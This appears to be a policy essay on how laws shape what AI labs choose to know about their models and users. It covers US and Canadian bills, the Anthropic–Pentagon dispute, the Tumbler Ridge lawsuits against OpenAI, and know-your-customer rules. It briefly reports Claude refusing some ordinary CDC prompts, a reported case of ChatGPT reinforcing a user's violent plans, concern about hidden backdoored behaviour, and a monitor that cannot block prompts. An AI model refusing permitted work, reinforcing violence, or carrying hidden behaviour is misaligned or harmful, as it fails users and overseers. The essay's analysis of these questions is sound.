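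California and New York have done little to reduce this dependence. California legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law also omits third-party audits. Large developers must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they are allowed to report that they used none.

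The Code normally requires a lab to have independent evaluators test a model before release. The lab can go without them if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the lab generally has to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 working days. These rules would protect an evaluator that disagreed with the lab, but the lab chooses which evaluators get access, using criteria it writes.

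Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that labs properly investigate their models' risks. This power would go beyond testing the models, because a regulator could ask why a lab had stopped a test early or never planned one.

### The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills

Two bills in the US Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would give the federal government a much larger role. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them with a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which would also change liability. None of the three had become law by December 4. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the MONITOR Act would override stronger state laws, but a Trump executive order directs federal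 agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. DWT thinks SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be prime targets.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator insisted on good evidence of safety, a lab couldn't release a model it hadn't tested, much as a chemical company can't sell a substance without submitting data under REACH. This would be the strongest incentive to test in any of these laws, but because the rule applies at release, it would do little about models that labs use only internally.

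The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on what labs choose to know would depend heavily on how the regulator used its power to block models. If the regulator relied on its own evaluations, a lab would gain little by remaining ignorant of its model's dangers. If the regulator relied mainly on the labs' results, a thorough test could lead it to block a model that might have been released after a weaker test.

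## Anthropic, Palantir and the Pentagon

Testing can show a lab what its model could do for an army, but not how an army uses it. In early 2026 a dispute arose over whether Anthropic had tried to find that out. Pentagon officials say an Anthropic executive asked the software company Palantir whether the US military had used its model, Claude, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denies this. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The evidence only partly supports the view that this was punishment for asking a question.

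### Two accounts of one conversation

Palantir sells data-analysis software to the military and began offering Claude to the Pentagon through its products in 2024. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'* (Mathews, 2026) reports that Palantir became the Pentagon's main channel for using Claude. Claude was also the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks.

US forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation itself (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*). A source in a Washington Post report mentioned only its use in the preparations (*After a deadly raid, an AI power struggle erupts at the Pentagon*, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer). Neither report established what Claude did. Albergotti (2026) thought Claude had played no meaningful role (*Palantir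 partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*).

In the Pentagon officials' account, the conversation took place soon after the raid, at one of Palantir's regular check-ins with Anthropic. An Anthropic executive asked, in a way that suggested disapproval, whether the military had used Claude. The Palantir executive worried that Anthropic might resist such uses and told the Pentagon.

Anthropic calls this account false. It says it hasn't discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir and other partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". It later suggested in court that the episode was a misunderstanding. The two sides could be describing the same conversation, which one took as disapproval and the other as a technical discussion, but no public record settles this.

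### What Anthropic could see

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's later lawsuits, describes in unusual detail what a lab can see in a closed network. It relies on evidence from Anthropic that the government didn't rebut. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it has no access to it, so it can't read prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The version for national security customers, Claude Gov, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before approving it for use.

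Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy, which was only a contract term. If an analyst used Claude to search the phone records of an entire American city, Anthropic would find out only if somebody with access told it.

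Anthropic therefore had almost no way to check compliance except by asking its partners or the Pentagon. A source told Axios that the company was confident the military had always followed its policy. Since Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, that confidence must have rested largely on what others told it. If its denial is accurate and it never discussed specific operations except on technical points, it also had little chance of discovering a violation. Anthropic's ignorance came mostly from the network's secrecy rather than from a decision not to look, although it did choose to sell its model for use there.

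### "All lawful uses"

The disagreement over contract terms began before the raid. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that to supply Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform, it had to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also said AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address.

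A senior official gave the opposing view in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. He said it was often unclear what the two bans covered, and that the military couldn't negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly refusing a task. Albergotti makes a related argument by comparing Anthropic to a fighter jet maker, which might warn the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but doesn't ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison works fairly well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic was worried about reliability, but less well for surveillance, where it was partly worried about how much Claude would make possible.

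Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders offered at a meeting on December 4, 2025, to consider exceptions to the bans if the military called the company in real time. Anthropic would then have known about some of the most sensitive uses before they happened. Michael described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain", and a commander would understandably not want to call a software company during an operation. A duty to report such uses afterwards would have given Anthropic similar information without giving it a veto.

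On January 9 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

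The formal designation followed on March 3, and the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. One law, Section 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the designation under this law. She found that openly insisting on contract terms was nothing like sabotage, and that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it.

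The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, among other things. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision under this law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions but held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two courts disagree more about why the Pentagon acted than about what the laws mean.

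Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the 2018 law for deliberate and deceptive subversion, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court decides, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

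### The government's security argument

The Pentagon's main stated concern was that a supplier could interfere with a model the military was relying on. In a memo dated March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government dropped this argument in the California case after Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't access models already in use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into the next version. The appeals court accepted the related point that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military can't keep using old ones forever.

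The military has good reason to worry that a model might refuse a task. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Hidden behaviour would be harder to fix because a buyer might not be able to train it away, as *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

But every lab that supplies new versions of a model could do the same. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other opaque AI models. The difference was that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

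### Was Anthropic punished for asking?

The alleged question to Palantir was one of the Pentagon's stated reasons for that distrust. Michael's memo listed several things that had increased the risk, ending with the claim that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" in operations their contract clearly permitted. He wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Several people briefed on the matter told Albergotti that the conversation had caused a rupture between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

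However, there are strong reasons to doubt that it was the main cause. The argument over terms began before the raid, and Hegseth's ultimatum concerned those terms. The sides had also clashed over other matters. In 2025 Anthropic had refused to let contractors working with federal law enforcement use Claude for some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens, and had lobbied against a bill to block state AI laws.

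Before the designation, Amodei also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its tools in the operation. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon probably wouldn't have been preparing to sign a new contract if it couldn't tolerate a supplier that asked questions. Neither court treated the alleged question as the main cause.

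The alleged question probably contributed to the designation, but there is little evidence that it would have led to one without the dispute over terms. Anthropic denies having investigated a customer, so the case cannot show what happens to a lab that does so openly. It does show that a conversation can damage a supplier when an intermediary passes on its own impression of what the supplier meant. In the Pentagon's account, Palantir's executive inferred disapproval, and that inference later became one of the reasons in an official memo.

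The rulings matter more for what other suppliers will choose to know. Lin wrote that a technology supplier doesn't become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions". But Henderson warned that the appeals court's reading of the broader law would make a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. A lab usually asks how a customer uses its model so that it can enforce its terms, and the Pentagon could treat such questions as evidence that the lab is willing to enforce them. A cautious lab might therefore keep a ban in its contract and never check whether the customer obeys it. Anthropic's restrictions had caused no such trouble for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret security clearance.

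### What rival labs accepted

In February a defence official told the Washington Post that OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted an "all lawful purposes" standard on unclassified networks and were negotiating over classified ones. Axios reported that all three had agreed to lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users for their work with the Pentagon. An official claimed that one of the three, which he didn't name, had also accepted that standard for classified work. The companies didn't respond to the Post's questions. These reports don't cover what the labs can find out about how the military uses their models.

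OpenAI announced another deal with the Pentagon at the end of February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. A lab can learn how its model is used from a safety layer only if it receives the results, and Anthropic never saw the results from Claude Gov's monitor.

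Accepting every lawful use also gives a lab less reason to ask how its model is used. If Anthropic had learned that its model was being used for mass surveillance, it could have objected under its contract even if the surveillance was legal. A lab with an "all lawful purposes" contract could object only to illegal uses, and it would have trouble judging whether a classified operation was legal. But the Pentagon demanded these terms, so they don't show that the other labs wanted to avoid knowing.

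### How far the case generalises

Few customers could do to a supplier what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. A hospital that resented a lab's questions could stop buying its model, but it couldn't bar other companies from dealing with the lab. A hospital also has fewer secrets than an army and could describe most of its uses of the model without endangering anyone. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for companies that work with the national security sector. The direct legal threat is mostly confined to such companies.

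Palantir's position as an intermediary is much more common. Palantir depends heavily on government business, just as a company that makes clinical notes software depends on hospitals. If a lab asked the software company whether a hospital was using the notes to rank patients, the company might warn the hospital or discourage the lab from asking again. Ordinary customers also have some power, as Anthropic found when businesses objected to its data retention plan. A customer that dislikes questions can move to a lab that doesn't ask them, which is a reason to require every lab to ask.

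## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Unlike Anthropic, which couldn't see what the military did with Claude, OpenAI could see what people wrote to ChatGPT. In June 2025, its systems flagged one user's conversations about gun violence. OpenAI banned her account but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The company now faces 41 lawsuits, and much of the case against it comes from its own monitoring.

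### What OpenAI confirms and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI says it concluded in 2025 that the threat fell below its threshold for notifying police, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, then opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the attack. Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted police to the banned account.

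Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes the first seven suits, which allege that an OpenAI safety team urged managers to notify the authorities and that the managers only closed the account. According to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), thirty more suits filed in September also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team. OpenAI calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision and denies that public relations played any role. Its statement to Bond doesn't address whether the safety team recommended notifying the authorities.

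The government of British Columbia has also sued, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). That may be true, but the plaintiffs would have to show what the police could have done with the conversations eight months before the attack.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that under the province's wrongful death rules some families could recover little more than funeral costs. The choice of court could therefore greatly change how much of the harm OpenAI pays for, regardless of what it knew. On November 18 the company asked the federal court in California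 to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

In the latest ruling, on December 3, the judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs on December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. She didn't decide whether OpenAI should have warned anyone.

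### If OpenAI had never looked

A plaintiff suing OpenAI for negligence generally has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the harm. Most of the evidence of a breach comes from OpenAI's monitoring. A company can hardly call violence unforeseeable if its software flagged the danger and, as the plaintiffs allege, two employees read the conversations and thought the threat credible. The ban also hurts OpenAI's case because it shows that the company took the conversations seriously enough to act.

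If OpenAI had done no monitoring, Van Rootselaar could have had the same conversations, but there would have been no flag, no review and no advice for managers to reject. The plaintiffs could not say that OpenAI knew and kept quiet. They could say that a careful company would have screened for violent plans, but they would first have to persuade a court that OpenAI had a duty to look. That would be harder than arguing that OpenAI had to report what it had already found, a duty OpenAI also disputes.

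The plaintiffs would still have a claim that didn't depend on what anyone at OpenAI knew. One of the April complaints alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was designed to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". If so, the product was defective whether or not an employee ever read a conversation. The magazine Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and advised her on improving it. The chat logs may show whether that report is right. But a plaintiff needs a transcript to prove such a claim, and couldn't get one from a lab that kept no conversations.

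OpenAI would therefore have been protected from part of these lawsuits if it had not known of the danger. A lab that reads about the case could conclude that the worst choice is to monitor for threats and not report them. It can avoid this by reporting more threats or by looking for fewer.

The second account raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The plaintiffs say OpenAI failed to act on it, and OpenAI answers that it didn't know about it. If only actual knowledge counts, OpenAI has a better defence for the months after the ban than for the month of the ban, even though it had already judged the same person too dangerous to keep as a user. Such a rule would give labs little reason to check whether banned users come back.

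### When testing helps the defence

OpenAI has used its safety work as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued in a California state court that August. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. In its answer, OpenAI pointed to the testing it had done before releasing GPT-4o and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

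The flags and the tests are both safety records. A test before release concerns users in general and can show that a company took care, but a flag concerns one person on one day, so people may ask what the company did next. A lawyer who wanted only to reduce a lab's liability might favour plenty of general testing and very little review of individual conversations. YouTube faced a similar incentive under copyright law, because knowing that much of its traffic was infringing was legally safer than knowing that a particular clip was.

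Test records can help plaintiffs too. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o ahead of a Google product. If the documents support this allegation, the Raines could use a record that OpenAI cites as evidence of care to argue that it rushed. A lab deciding whether to run a test can't know whether it will help or hurt the lab in court, so a cautious lab might run only tests it expects to pass. But a lab with no tests would have nothing to cite in its defence, which gives it some reason to test even where the law doesn't require it.

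### The therapist's duty

American law doesn't usually require people to warn others about a third person's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the university's Berkeley campus that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained the man at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

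In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient is seriously dangerous. Because the duty covered what therapists should have known, called constructive knowledge, they couldn't escape it by avoiding the question of whether a patient was dangerous. California's legislature later narrowed the rule, so a therapist can now be liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

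Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. This is a good answer to the statute, but it is weaker against the reasoning in *Tarasoff*. The court there based the duty on the therapist's relationship with the patient and ability to recognise the danger, and the plaintiffs say OpenAI's reviewers did recognise the danger in this case.

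But a therapist knows a few dozen patients well, while OpenAI's reviewers see flagged text from strangers. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that Van Rootselaar threatened an identifiable person. According to the September complaints, the reviewers saw a threat to "real people", but that phrase could refer to a named classmate or to nobody in particular.

### Would a duty to report make labs look less?

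The answer depends on what triggers the duty.

| Rule | A lab that finds a threat and stays silent | A lab that never looks |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to warn | Not liable for its silence | Not liable |
| Duty to report known threats | Liable | Not liable |
| Duty to report threats it knows or should know about | Liable | Liable if a careful lab would have looked and found the threat |
| Duty to monitor and report | Breaks the law | Breaks the law |

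OpenAI's position corresponds to the first row. Its one real advantage is that a lab can monitor as much as it likes without creating a duty for itself, which was also the reasoning behind Section 230. But the lab then has no legal reason to act on what it finds. Under the second row, the lab has a reason to act on what it finds, but also a reason not to look. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants mandatory reporting, and told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. A reporting law that applied only to known threats would still let those people decide how hard to look.

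Labs might also report too much. In a hypothetical service with 100 million users, suppose 10 are planning an attack. Reviewers catch 9 of them and wrongly flag one in every 100,000 other users. Police then receive about 1,009 reports, fewer than 1% of which concern a real plan. With a higher threshold, the reviewers might wrongly flag only one user in a million but catch just 6 attackers. Police would then receive about 106 reports, nearly 6% of them real, but the reviewers would miss four attackers instead of one. Any search for very rare people involves this trade-off. A lab that faces heavy penalties for missed attacks and none for mistaken reports will choose the lower threshold. That burdens the police and about a thousand people who were only venting or writing a novel.

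Some users would respond to more reporting by saying less. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, worries that strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to people who need them. There is some evidence for this concern from therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may hide violent thoughts from a therapist who has to report them, or therapists may avoid dangerous patients. A single statistical study of therapy can't predict what ChatGPT's users would do, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always prevents more violence.

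A duty to monitor addresses only the objection that labs would monitor conversations less. Under the rule in the last row of the table, a lab that switched off its monitoring would break the law immediately, and a regulator could discover this without waiting for an attack. But the duty would worsen the privacy problem, because the law would require software to examine everyone's conversations. A state that orders such searches may also face constitutional challenges, as with scanning for child abuse images.

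The pressure to over-report is easier to reduce. A law could punish labs for having no reasonable process and protect those that follow one but misjudge a case. Reviewers could then decide against calling the police without exposing their employer to a lawsuit each time. OpenAI might benefit from such a rule if its reviewers had applied a sensible threshold and misjudged the case, but probably not if managers had overruled them to protect the company's image.

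### What Canada and the United States have done since

Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026) four months after the shooting. The bill covers large public chatbots that can simulate a human relationship. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately end the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

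The bill would require a new commission to issue guidelines on when companies "should" notify the RCMP, but it doesn't directly require companies to report to the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI said in April that it notifies police of an "imminent and credible" risk. Conversations eight months before an attack could easily meet the bill's standard but not OpenAI's.

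The bill gives companies only a limited reason to look for harmful content, and states that they don't have to search for it proactively. Software would have to recognise a threat before interrupting the conversation, but the bill doesn't require an employee to read the exchange afterwards, so a company might comply without any of its staff learning who made the threat. Companies would have to disclose their criteria for notifying police, "if any", and summarise any research they had done on harmful chatbot behaviour. As under SB 53, a company that had done no such research would have nothing to summarise.

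Privacy advocates have the opposite worry. An Epoch Times article on the bill's chatbot rules points to the incentives that unclear duties create when penalties can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. The final balance will depend heavily on later regulations, since the bill leaves dozens of important issues to them, according to Geist (2026) in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

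The United States has no federal law requiring AI companies to report threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act permits but doesn't require the companies it covers to disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but doesn't require companies to tell the police about threats to others. For now, OpenAI's own policy matters more than any of these laws. After the shooting, the company told the Canadian government that it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to police.

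### If another company had built the chatbot

OpenAI ran both the model and the service, so it held Van Rootselaar's conversations and account. Suppose instead that a small company had built a companionship app on OpenAI's API, and Van Rootselaar had typed the same words into the app.

Under Bill C-34, the duties would fall on the app company as the service's "operator", not on the lab that supplied the model. If the app had too few users to meet the bill's threshold, neither company would have these duties unless the government designated the app. In the blog post *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, arcanistzed objects that a small operator can change its filters and instructions but usually can't retrain the model, and proposes that the commission consider how much control each operator has. This would be fair to small companies, but the duties they couldn't perform would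 go unmet unless the lab took them on.

A *Tarasoff* claim would also fit the app company better, because it has the relationship with the user. The lab could argue that it only supplied a component. Yet the lab is more likely to have classifiers and trained investigators who can recognise violent plans. It may see the threat without knowing who wrote it. The app company has the user's name or email address but may never read the conversation. With zero data retention, the lab might keep a classifier's warning but not the text that triggered it.

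A workable rule would divide the duty according to what each company can see. The lab would screen the traffic and promptly pass serious warnings to the app company, which would identify the user, review the conversation and decide whether to call the police. If the lab had to warn only about threats it happened to notice, it could avoid that duty by turning off its classifiers for API customers. If the app company ran an open-weights model on its own computers, the model's developer would see none of the traffic, so the app company would have to screen it too.

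## Know-your-customer rules

A law can divide duties according to what each company already knows, or it can require a company to find out who its customers are and what they want. Banks have worked under know-your-customer (KYC) rules of this kind for decades. In AI, governments have mostly tried to apply such rules to companies that provide computing power, while labs have adopted parts of them for their most capable models.

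### How a bank checks a customer

Suppose a company that exports used cars asks an American bank for an account. The bank collects the company's name, address and tax number and checks them against documents or databases. Because the person opening the account may be acting for someone else, the bank must also identify anyone who owns 25% or more of the company, and one person who runs it. The bank must verify these people's identities, but it can generally take the company's word that they are the owners unless it has reason to doubt it.

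Next the bank asks what the account is for. The exporter might expect 40 payments a month from dealers in West Africa, averaging $8,000. Cross-border trade raises the company's risk rating, so the bank asks more questions and watches the account more closely. If $900,000 then arrives in a week from a firm with no connection to cars, the bank's software raises an alert and an employee investigates. A bank that "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime must report it to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, generally within 30 days and without telling the customer.

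"Reason to suspect" is a form of constructive knowledge, so leaving the alert unread is no defence. American law also protects banks from lawsuits over these reports, which reduces the legal risk of knowing. And because monitoring is compulsory, a bank that doesn't monitor breaks the law. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years, partly to hold down costs. But the authorities took years to act, so even when monitoring is compulsory, inspectors need to check whether it works.

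Ownership is the weakest part of the check. In 2021 Congress created a national register of companies' real owners, which might have let banks check customers' answers against it. The Trump administration has eliminated most of that reporting (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). In November 2026 FinCEN also proposed changing banks' duties. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the changes concern immigration status and how often banks collect ownership information. The FDIC (2026), the federal deposit insurer, welcomed the proposal because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats.

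### What the checks achieve and cost

In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, argued in 2020 that banks and other businesses spend over a hundred times more on compliance than governments recover from criminals. These rough estimates measure money recovered, not crime prevented, and nobody knows how much more criminals would launder if they could open accounts under false names. Still, the figures give reason to doubt that know-your-customer rules would stop most misuse of AI.

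American financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that law enforcement followed up a median of about 4% of their reports. Banks benefit if that number looks low, and a report can help the police without anyone contacting the bank. But banks do have a reason to report too much. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models a government agency that can't examine every transaction and relies on a bank to tell it where to look. As fines for missed launderers rise, the bank reports more doubtful cases. If it reports everyone, the agency learns nothing from the reports. One remedy Takáts proposes is to charge banks a fee for each report. A similar fee would be worth considering for AI labs that have to report dangerous users.

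Banks also turn honest customers away. If a bank earns $2,000 a year from a small money-transfer shop and careful monitoring costs $5,000, it will close the account even if it is certain the owner is honest. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers. A lab under similar rules would have the same reason to drop a small customer in a sensitive field, such as a two-person firm that studies viruses.

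### "Do not self-blind"

American export controls come closer than banking law to addressing strategic ignorance explicitly. Many of these rules apply only if the exporter knows what the buyer will do with the goods or where they will end up. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, has published guidance since 1996 on what exporters should do under that standard. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability", and officials can infer such awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts", according to a passage quoted by MassPoint, a law firm.

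The guidance starts with "red flags", such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, or a buyer who is reluctant to discuss how it will use a product. An exporter that notices one has to inquire. If it can't explain the red flag and ships anyway, it may be found to have had the knowledge that makes the sale illegal. The guidance also tells exporters not to cut off information that reaches them in the ordinary course of business, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning the end use. Such a policy doesn't protect a company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so managers gain little by keeping a worrying email from the compliance department.

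This would have caught conduct like the fryer maker's in *Global-Tech*, where the company kept one crucial fact from its own lawyer. It does much less about a company that has never looked, because without a red flag or a specific legal requirement, exporters have no general duty to inquire and can rely on what the customer tells them.

That gap is wider for a lab than for a laser maker. An engineer who sells lasers talks to the buyer, so learning the end use is part of the job. A lab can sell access through a web form that asks only for an email address and a bank card. It then has no sales staff to tell not to ask questions, and it won't see customers evade questions that the form doesn't ask. The lab decides what it will learn in the normal course of business when it designs the form. A rule against self-blinding therefore needs to list the questions that suppliers of self-service products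 must ask.

### Checking who rents computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed applying KYC to companies that rent out AI chips, mostly cloud companies. At the time, these companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced chips. Under the proposal, a provider would check any customer whose use passed a threshold, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The provider could also cut off a dangerous customer immediately, while a government can't recall a chip after export.

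The threshold would be a total number of computing operations, which a provider can estimate from its bills. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵. If the threshold were 2 × 10²⁵, the provider would know it had to check the customer without reading any of the customer's data. But if the customer split the work equally between two cloud companies, each would handle only about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither would have to check. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. A customer could also split the work between two accounts under different names at the same company, so providers need to identify the real owner of each account.

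In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and determine whether foreigners were using US data centres to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). The rule also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, as National Law Review explains. i2Coalition (2024), an internet industry group, objected that the department had misjudged how much information providers can get about customers and had given too little guidance on what counts as an adequate check. The first objection is stronger for a provider that sells through resellers than for one that bills customers directly.

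The proposal does not seem to have advanced since consultation closed on April 29, 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on which the proposal's AI provisions were based. But the proposal also relied on a 2021 order about foreign cyberattacks, and a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register still cites that order, so the department could probably revive the identity checks.

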